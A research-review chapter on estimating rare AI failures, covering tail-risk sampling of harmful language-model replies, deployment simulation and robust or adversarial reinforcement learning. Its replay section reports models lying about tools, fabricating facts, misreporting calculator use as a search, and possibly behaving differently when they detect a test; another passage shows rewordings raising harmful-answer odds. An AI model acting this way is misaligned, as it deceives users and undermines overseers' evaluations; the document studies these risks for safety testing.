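A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Here, the prompt is the environment's move, and the draws are the policy's own chance moves.

Most safety tests sample only one or a few replies per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. The requests used no special wording to get around safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least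 once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes it more likely to comply. They sample replies from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Both models assign an exact probability to any text, so the weights can be calculated exactly. They can also mix some of the original model's probabilities into each draw so that the unsafe version can produce any reply the original can, which satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate.

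The results match those of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and another language model to classify replies as harmful. The comparison with plain sampling provides little evidence about accuracy for rarer events, since 10,000 plain samples are too few to check an estimate of one in a million.

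*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on events as rare as one in a billion, choosing events whose true probability could be worked out independently. The method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then weights each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. This ratio is a product over all the reply's tokens, so small changes compound in a long reply. If the copy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely. The copy may also learn a few easy ways to produce the event and neglect others that matter more in the original model. An engineer would then see many failures in the test and still underestimate the rate.

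Their method therefore keeps the copy closer to the original whenever the weights become too uneven. For events that depended on which tokens appeared and had probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with retraining included. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples each on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That may be enough to tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion.

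Other methods are designed to avoid the weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift sampling toward unfinished replies that seem likely to lead to the event. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often several blends comply, plot the logarithm of this rate against the share of the original model, and extend the line to the original model alone. This needed up to 30 times fewer replies than plain sampling to distinguish prompts that the model answers at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts that it never answered. The method ranked prompts well in this test, but ranking is easier than estimating each rate accurately. Pernice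 and Aranguri warn that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

These methods mostly estimate the risk of a prompt that the tester already has. After release, a model may receive a million times as many prompts as the test contained, and some will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how risky the worst of those prompts will be.

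Researchers first find the probability that the model responds to each test prompt with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if no sampled reply was harmful. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has about 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 at 100,000, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will have a probability of about 0.0004.

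This pattern is a straight line on a suitable scale. Jones and colleagues give a prompt that produces the failure with probability *p* a score of −log(−log *p*). They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough out in the tail.

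The forecasts were tested on 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most experiments measured risk as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed without sampling replies. Forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some errors were large enough to bring the average across all settings to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

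Small risks add up over many prompts, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one harmful reply in a whole deployment. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the trick, but a deployment with a million prompts will include it about ten times. A forecast based on a test that missed the trick describes only ordinary prompts.

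*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this error mathematically. Chance variation in the test prompts usually makes the forecast a little too high. If the tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. But if the later prompts include a rare, high-risk kind that the test set lacks, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts of the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

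A better forecasting formula won't help if the risks of common prompts carry no information about the risks of rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that the highest risks in a large set of prompts lie close to the line fitted to a small set. They mostly allow only changes that would lower a risk. On new test sets, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password, and by a factor of 14 in a small navigation task with traps. However, the training prompts included the rare, risky kinds, and the test sets contained only kinds of prompt that the training had covered. The results therefore don't show that the forecasts would be right about a kind of attack that nobody had thought of.

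### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can also take test prompts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent user conversations with an older model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader measures the actual rate.

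OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error across these releases was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows five of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

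| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming that the rate would not change would have been closer. Over all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation did no better than that assumption on the study's main statistical measure. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell before release which kinds will change that much.

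The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, it got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models failed on, got 7 right.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched real use, but for some kinds of misbehaviour they were far off. The largest errors therefore came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how web searches and other tools respond. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering may remove many of them. In a separate study of coding agents, another language model imitated the tools, with access to the original files and records of earlier tool responses. A model asked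 to tell the real runs from the simulated ones did no better than chance.

GPT-5.2 also classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% versus 5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% for each group of traditional tests. This matters if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

The method samples directly from a realistic distribution, so rare events seldom appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could test risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling, a form of importance sampling. This would still miss conversations that past users had no reason to start, perhaps because the new model has a new tool, and prompts with a hidden trigger that nobody has sent yet.

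### What an adversary can change

Each of these rates depends on a distribution that somebody chose or recorded. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long replies, using only the replies. They raise the length limit in steps and multiply the shares that pass each step, so if a tenth pass at each of three steps, the estimated probability is one in 1,000. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution that turns random numbers into tokens. This allows a fair comparison between models, but the estimates vary substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say that the estimates do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

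An estimate for one fixed prompt is more robust because the model draws its own tokens, much as a policy with smoothing draws its own noise. The probability of a harmful reply is therefore the same whoever sends the prompt, as long as the developer keeps the sampling settings. Angell and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly 0.93 times in a million. Someone who could only repeat that question would need about 3.2 million attempts for a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer.

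But users can word the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For the riskiest rewording of this question, the estimated probability was 0.19, which reduces the number of attempts to 15.

The humanoid's failure rate depends just as much on how its starting poses are chosen. It falls once in 110,000 episodes if the poses come from the distribution that Uesato and colleagues used, but it would fall about once in 33 episodes if an opponent could choose the poses using the researchers' failure predictor.

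## Planning for the worst case in a set of models

Every failure rate in the last section depends on one distribution of conditions. A planner can instead keep a set of models that fit the data and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. This is the idea behind robust Markov decision processes (MDPs), which researchers have studied actively since the mid-2000s, according to Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

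### The worst model for each policy

An ordinary MDP has a single list *P* of transition probabilities. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every list the designer considers plausible. Let *R*(π, *P*) be the average total reward of policy π if *P* is correct, where a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value for some discount factor γ below one. The planner looks for the policy that achieves

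max_π min_{P∈𝒫} *R*(π, *P*).

If the true probabilities lie in the set, the chosen policy earns at least this much on average.

There are far too many policies and models to compare them all, so the planner works one state at a time. Let *V*(*s*) be the best worst-case reward from state *s* onwards, and let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the immediate reward for action *a*. The robust Bellman equation is

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ min [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′)].

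The minimum runs over the distributions that the set allows after action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over the next states *s*′. Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for an ordinary MDP.

Robust value iteration solves the equation by setting every *V*(*s*) to zero, then repeatedly computing the right-hand side for all states and using the results as the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. The inner minimum is easy to compute if the set gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. The program starts every next state at its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper limits. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) note in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* that this takes little more than linear time in the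 number of possible next states.

### Why each state and action gets its own set

The Bellman equation assumes that the worst probabilities for one state-action pair do not restrict those for any other. A set of models with this property is called (*s*, *a*)-rectangular. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the best policy for general sets is NP-hard, even if the sets are convex. The problem remains tractable if the probabilities are linked across actions within each state but not across states, though the best policy may then have to randomise.

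Rectangularity can make the guarantee much weaker. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the system repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ only in which action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, a policy that ignores the past can guarantee only about 2.4, by choosing with a coin toss every time. A policy with memory can guarantee about 4.3 by choosing with a coin toss the first time and then always using the better action, which the first outcome reveals.

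The smallest rectangular set that contains both models also contains a model that nobody thought possible, in which both actions lead to the bad state. Every policy earns 0 under that model, so the planner can no longer guarantee more than 0.

A rectangular set covers some environments that change over time. The Bellman equation allows a new worst case at every visit to a state, so the guarantee still holds if the probabilities drift or an opponent adjusts them, provided they stay within the set.

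### What the robot's log supports

For the delivery robot, the engineer can build the set of models from the log of 10,000 short trips, which contains ten door closures and no hits. The 95% upper limits are about 0.0017 for the probability of a closure and 0.26 for the probability that a closure ends in a hit. Suppose the short route saves 1 unit per trip and a hit loses 10,000.

Robust planning works backwards from the position where the robot can be hit. The worst model there has a hit probability of 0.26, for an expected loss of about 2,600. At the door, the worst model has a closure probability of 0.0017, so the expected loss per trip is about 0.0017 × 2,600 = 4.4, which corresponds to a crash rate of about 0.00044 per trip. At the depot, the short route is therefore worth 1 − 4.4 = −3.4 compared with the long one, so the robust policy takes the long route.

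| Model | Probability of closure | Probability of hit after closure | Crash cost per short trip | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the log | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | Short |
| True probabilities | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Short |
| Worst model in the set | 0.0017 | 0.26 | 4.4 | Long |

A planner that treats the estimates as correct happens to choose the route with the better average, but the log provides little evidence for that choice. If the true hit probability were 0.2, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing no hits in ten closures. The planner would then take the short route and lose 1 unit per trip on average.

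The robust calculation is looser than it needs to be for this one policy. The earlier limit of 0.0003, from the crash count alone, gives a cost of only 3 per trip. The robust figure is higher because the rectangular set lets both probabilities reach their upper limits together. But the planner can use the same intervals to evaluate policies the robot has never tried, as long as they lead through the same positions.

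If two limits each have 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold can be as low as 90%. For 95% overall, the engineer can use two 97.5% limits, which are wider and raise the worst cost to about 5.7. Schnitzer and colleagues describe this widening as a practical problem for large models. If the delivery robot's model had 1,000 probabilities and each got an equal share of the permitted error, the upper limit on the hit probability would rise from 0.26 to 0.63.

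More data make the policy less cautious. Suppose the log grows to 100,000 trips, with 100 closures and one hit. The two 95% limits fall to about 0.0012 and 0.047, the worst cost falls to 0.55, and the robust policy switches to the short route, where it will crash about once in 100,000 trips. Robust planning helps with the data gap, but the objective gap remains because the planner still maximises an average under a worse model.

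Planning with these intervals also doesn't protect the robot from a person who wants to trap it. That person could close the door and hit the robot every time, but the set only includes models in which at most 26% of closures end in a hit. To allow for this behavior, the engineer has to let both probabilities range from 0 to 1, whatever the log shows. In the worst model, the robot then crashes on every short trip, which the environment can also cause in the exact solution of the delivery game.

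### Moves that never appeared in the log

The log contains no hits, so the interval from 0 to 0.26 exists only because the engineer listed a hit as a possible move. If a program builds the model from the log alone, the robot's release is the only outcome after a closure, so it has probability 1 in every model in the set. The worst-case crash cost is then zero, the same as the estimate, and the robust policy takes the short route.

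Many methods define the set as all distributions within some distance of the estimate. Whether such a set can include an unseen move depends on the distance measure. The total-variation distance between distributions *P* and *Q* is half the sum of |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)| over all states. If the estimate gives a hit probability of 0, a total-variation set of radius 0.05 allows hit probabilities up to 0.05, as long as the model includes the crash as a state.

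Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, behaves differently. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use the set of distributions *P* with

KL(*P* ‖ *P*⁰) = Σ *P*(*s*) log(*P*(*s*)/*P*⁰(*s*)) ≤ *d*,

where *P*⁰ is the distribution at the centre and *d* is the radius. If *P*⁰ gives a hit probability zero and *P* does not, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. No finite radius can therefore add a hit. The set can still make a known move much more likely. With a radius of about 0.014, for instance, a closure probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.01.

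Relative entropy is not symmetric, and *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that its two orders lead to different conditions on the support. In the reverse order, KL(*P*⁰ ‖ *P*), the set can add an unseen move but cannot remove one that the estimate includes. For the delivery robot, the choice makes the following difference:

| Set around an estimate of "no hits" | Largest hit probability in the set |
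|---|---|
| KL(*P* ‖ *P*⁰) at most *d* | 0, for every finite *d* |
| KL(*P*⁰ ‖ *P*) at most *d* | 1 − e^(−*d*) |
| Total variation at most σ | σ |

With *d* = ln(20)/10, or about 0.30, the reverse order gives 0.26, which is exactly the 95% limit from ten closures without a hit.

A set of models that can add moves may also add impossible ones. With a total-variation radius of 0.001 around every distribution, the robot in the worst model crashes on average once in 1,000 steps from any position, even on the long route, where nothing can hit it. The designer can prevent this by listing the states that each action may lead to, but that list may again omit the forklift.

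### How many samples a robust policy needs

The difference between the sets also affects how much data a learner needs. Wang, Bastian and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. The learner estimates the central distribution *P*⁰ from these samples and runs robust value iteration on the set around its estimate. Let *S* and *A* be the numbers of states and actions, and *p* the smallest probability above zero in *P*⁰. To get within ε of the best robust policy when the radius *d* is below 1, the learner needs at most about

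*SA*/((1 − γ)³ε²) × [1 + min(e^(*d*/*p*), √*d*/*p*, 1/*p*) + √*d*/(1 − γ)]

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The part before the brackets is the number for an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.99, *d* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.001, the brackets come to 111. If *p* is one in a million, they come to about 100,000.

The rarest move matters because if a learner has not seen it, every model in the learner's set will give it zero probability, while the worst model in the true set may make it common. Wang, Bastian and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that a factor of 1/*p* is unavoidable unless the radius is fairly small. Once the radius *d* reaches ln(1/*p*), which is about 6.9 for *p* = 0.001, the worst model can put all its probability on any possible next state. Only the support, meaning which next states are possible, then matters, and the learner needs about *SA*/*p* samples whatever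 the value of ε.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues summarise earlier results in which the minimum number of samples needed for total-variation sets does not depend on *p*. A total-variation set around the estimate can include a move the learner has never seen, so missing a very rare move changes the worst case only slightly. These bounds concern discounted rewards, so they are consistent with the impossibility result for "never crash".

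Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, drop the discounting and study the average reward per step over an endless run. They also use total-variation sets, with a radius of at most σ, and a simulator. Their bounds depend on the "span", which measures how much total reward a good starting state is worth compared with a bad one. If *H*₀ is the span for the central model and *H* the span for the robust problem, the learner needs about

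(*SA*/ε²) × min(*H*₀, *H*) samples if ε is above roughly σ*H*₀, and

(*SA*/ε²) × [min(*H*₀, *H*) + σ*H*²] if ε is smaller.

No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The threshold arises because changing the transition probabilities by σ lowers the average reward of the central model's best policy by at most σ*H*₀. With σ = 0.001 and *H*₀ = 20, that policy is within 0.02 of the best robust one, so a designer who can accept that loss does not need robust planning.

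The result assumes that under every policy and every model in the set, the system eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. A permanent crash breaks this assumption, because a robot on the long route and a wrecked robot would stay in different groups of states forever. The result could apply if someone repaired the robot and returned it to the depot after each crash.

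Both results rely on a simulator that can start anywhere. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026), the learner can sample only complete runs of games where two players move at the same time and have their own goals. The algorithm builds an uncertainty set from the data and uses it to compute strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If an exact equilibrium exists, the total payoff is also within ε of the best one. Otherwise, the algorithm may correctly certify that no exact equilibrium exists among strategies without memory.

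The learner must know the support of every transition (the set of possible next states), and it controls both players during learning. The bound on the number of runs it needs also grows with 1/*q*, where *q* is the smallest probability with which it can reach any relevant state and action. If a position can be reached only when a door closes, and the door closes once in 1,000 runs, *q* is at most 0.001, which multiplies the bound by at least 1,000. The guarantee is also weaker than a worst-case guarantee. At an equilibrium, an opponent can gain almost nothing by deviating, but one that cares only about causing harm may deviate anyway.

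Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the data needed. Schnitzer and colleagues study systems made of separate parts, such as a network of machines in which each machine's chance of failure depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. Ten machines in a ring have 1,024 joint states, and a table of all transitions between them has more than a million entries for each action. Since each machine has only two neighbours, 80 failure probabilities describe the same system. The learner can pool its data for each probability and divide the permitted error among far fewer estimates. In some experiments, this reduced the number of samples by orders of magnitude.

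The worst case is hard to compute because the probabilities of joint outcomes are products. Suppose one machine works with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that both work is at most 0.18, and it reaches 0.18 only if the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. The probability that only the first works is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A method that computes limits for each joint outcome separately would also allow 0.14 here, which is impossible. The guarantee stays valid with these extra models, because the larger set still contains all the real possibilities, but the policy becomes more cautious than necessary. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude many of the extra models with additional linear constraints.

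The saving depends on the machines failing independently once their neighbours' states are known. The set of models therefore excludes a power cut that stops all ten at once, even if the limits on each machine are correct.

### Carol and its learned model

Robots with continuous positions and speeds have infinitely many states, so a planner cannot list them in a table. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents Carol, a method that trains a neural-network policy for such a robot and computes a lower bound on the policy's reward under attack. As in policy smoothing, the adversary can change only what the policy observes. Here it may shift each number in the observation by up to a fixed amount at every step.

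Carol uses abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of values, rather than single numbers, through a calculation. In an example from the paper, the state is a number that starts at 1. The policy's action equals the number it observes, the next state is the state plus the action plus noise that averages zero, and the reward is the state plus the action. The adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5.

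In the first step, the policy observes a number between 0.5 and 1.5, so the reward is between 1.5 and 2.5. Ignoring noise, the next state is also between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation is therefore between 1 and 3, and the second reward is between 2.5 and 5.5. Over the two steps, the policy earns at least 4 on average under any attack, compared with 6 without an attack.

This calculation requires a formula for how the environment moves, which a reinforcement learner does not have. Carol therefore learns a model from data and widens every predicted state by an error margin. Let *q* now be the probability that the model's error in one step exceeds this margin. Carol averages its lower bounds over *N* simulated runs of *T* steps. If this average is *B* and the bounds have variance *v*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's true average reward under the worst attack is at least

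*B* − √(*v*/(δ*N*)) − (1 − (1 − *q*)ᵀ)*C*.

More simulated runs shrink the middle term but not the last one, which is there because the model is imperfect. In the experiments *q* was 0.1, so the factor in front of *C* is 0.65 for ten steps and 0.88 for twenty. *C* is proportional to the largest error the model makes anywhere, and it grows with the length of the run. If the model and policy together can increase a small deviation by 50% at every step, *C* is about 64 times as large for twenty steps as for ten.

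Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri report values of *B* as the certified rewards in their experiments, without subtracting the other two terms. They measured the model's error on a fifth of the recorded data, held out from training. This gives a reasonable estimate of the error in states like those recorded. But an attack may push the robot into states that the recordings hardly cover, and testing on a sample cannot establish the model's largest error across all states.

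They tested Carol on four simulated robots whose full episodes last 1,000 steps. Even for observation shifts of only 1/255, Carol could no longer certify a good reward after ten steps for the four-legged robot Ant, or after twenty for another robot, HalfCheetah. The trained policies did better against an actual attack with shifts about 13 times as large. On Ant, Carol's average reward fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while the reward of the method it builds on fell from 4,052 to 406. On one of the other robots, a rival method without such certificates withstood the attack better than Carol.

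Carol's bound, like the guarantee from policy smoothing, does not cover changes in how the environment itself behaves. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri leave those changes to future work.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

A robust policy may give up a lot of reward to guard against a model that is almost certainly wrong. With the true probabilities, the delivery robot loses 0.9 units per trip by taking the long route. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

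Their remedy chooses between policies that are equally good in the worst case. In their example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability *x* and another with probability 2*x*, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case *x* is 0 and neither action earns any reward, so robust value iteration rates them equally. But the second action is better for every other value of *x*. With *x* = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, it earns 4.5 in total and the first earns 2.9.

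A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than robust value iteration. Choosing such a policy does not worsen the worst-case result, but it helps only when several policies tie for the best worst-case result. The delivery robot would still take the long route, because that route is strictly better under the worst model.

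Another option is to exclude models in which every probability takes its worst value at once. Grand-Clément discusses "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states may depart from the central model. Suppose only one of the robot's two probabilities may differ from its estimate. The worst model then keeps the closure probability at 0.001 and raises the hit probability to 0.26, which lowers the worst cost from 4.4 to 2.6. The robot still takes the long route, but it would switch to the short one if a crash cost 3,000 instead of 10,000. Under the full rectangular set, it would take the long route even at that lower crash cost. Such a limit may be reasonable if the door and the hits have unrelated causes, but not if the same person controls both.

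## Training a policy against an adversary

Robust value iteration calculates the worst model in an uncertainty set one state at a time. A walking robot or a language model has far too many states for that. An engineer can instead train a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it for finding environment moves that make the policy do badly, and then train the policy on those failures. Once the policy handles those moves, the engineer trains the adversary to find new ones, and continues to alternate between the two.

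### From modelling errors to an opponent

Let *R*(μ, ν) be the average total reward of policy μ against adversary ν. The aim of the training is a policy that achieves

max_μ min_ν *R*(μ, ν).

This is the objective of robust planning, with an adversary in place of the worst model. A policy that achieves it has zero exploitability.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) pursued this objective with neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted policies trained in a simulator to keep working when friction or mass differed from the simulated values. Listing every possible difference is infeasible, so they treated the differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points opposing motion. They hoped that a policy trained to withstand an adversary's pushes would also withstand unfamiliar friction. Treating nature as an opponent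 is an idea from control theory, and they credit Morimoto and Doya with bringing it to reinforcement learning in 2005.

The algorithm alternates between training the policy against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen policy. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The engineer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. If the adversary has no force, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, but too much force makes learning unstable and may make the task impossible.

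In one task, a cart had to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the trained adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling, and could run out of track. A push in the opposite direction would have been easier to counter, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without on each of five simulated tasks. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on a running robot and 5,854 on a walking one, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. The two methods were about equal on the other three tasks. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the researchers changed mass and friction, and when they trained new adversaries against the finished policies. The test with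 new adversaries comes closest to measuring exploitability, but these adversaries pushed in the same places as the old ones, so the test doesn't cover opponents who can act in other ways, such as by tampering with the robot's sensors.

### Why taking turns may not reach the solution

The objective covers every possible adversary, but each training phase uses only the current one. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock. The adversary learns to play paper, the policy learns scissors, the adversary learns rock, the policy learns paper, and so on. The policy wins every round at the end of its own training phase and loses every round at the end of the adversary's. Its exploitability stays at 1 because it never learns to mix its moves.

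The delivery robot could cycle in a similar way. Suppose the adversary controls the door and can hit the robot. It learns to close the door and hit the robot, and the robot learns to take the long route. The adversary's actions at the door then no longer affect its reward, so further training gives it no reason to keep closing the door. If it drifts into leaving the door open, the robot will learn that the short route earns more reward again. An engineer who stops training at that point gets a robot that takes the short route and has just passed its test against the latest adversary.

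Pinto and colleagues settled for alternation because the exact methods they considered take time that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Training improves a neural network by small changes, so a policy or an adversary can also get stuck where no small change helps, even though a very different strategy would do much better.

Continuing to train against old opponents helps reduce the circling. If both players in rock-paper-scissors respond to the average of everything the other has played, those averages approach a third for each move, which is the solution. In the delivery game, an adversary from an early phase would still close the door, so a robot that keeps practising against it has a reason to stay on the long route.

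### Ships that practise on their own failures

The adversary can be a falsification search instead of a learner. An engineer runs the search against the current policy and adds the counterexamples it finds to the training scenarios. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* for a simulated ship that must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

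The rules are written in signal temporal logic. If another ship is on a collision course for a minute and the learning ship has to give way, the learning ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within 75 seconds and remove the danger of collision within 150 seconds. A ship that never meets another satisfies this rule trivially, so the search first changes the other ship's movements until the two ships meet, and then minimises the robustness value of the learning ship's response. The other ship must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the learning ship's fault.

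Each round of training searches for 16 new scenarios, with up to 320 simulations for each. Those it finds go into a pool of 1,024 scenarios, replacing the oldest, and the policy is trained on random draws from the pool. Müller and colleagues compared three search methods with a baseline trained on random encounters, and trained each version ten times. They then tested the policies on 10,000 random scenarios and on 10,000 from the pools that the searches had filled.

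| Measure | Random practice | Practice on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule when it applied, random scenarios | 78% | 89–90% |
| Followed the rule when it applied, adversarial scenarios | 36% | 72–73% |
| No violation, including trips where the rule never applied, random scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Reached its goal, random scenarios | 75% | 44–47% |

Training on counterexamples clearly improved the ships' behavior in encounters. The share of random trips with a violation hardly changed, though, because the rule applied on 33% to 38% of the retrained ships' trips and on only 21% of the baseline's. The retrained ships also reached their goals much less often. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and their example trips show the retrained ships making wider detours.

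The adversarial test scenarios came from the training pools, so a policy may have been trained on some of them. Most came from searches against other policies or earlier versions, and none came from a new search against the finished policy, which would probably find more violations than these figures suggest. Even so, ships using the finished policy broke the rule in more than a quarter of the adversarial encounters. Müller and colleagues say that guaranteeing compliance would require combining the policy with a safeguard, like the shields described earlier.

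### A population of fighters

To avoid circling, researchers often train against a population of opponents. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods in the video game Street Fighter II, with both players using the same character. Every method except the ordinary baseline trains two sides against each other. In independent learning, each side faces only the other's current version, and in the "two-timescale" variant one side learns faster than the other. The other three methods keep a population. Fictitious self-play trains against a mixture of past opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly works out a good mixture of the strategies found so far and adds a response to it. League training, which DeepMind developed for the game StarCraft II, also includes "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main players.

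Li and colleagues then froze the best fighter from each method and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. Each pair of figures in the table refers to fighters on the left and right of the screen. The Elo rating measures strength against the other fighters in the comparison.

| Training method | Elo rating | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training against the game's own opponent | – | 99% / 99% |
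| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
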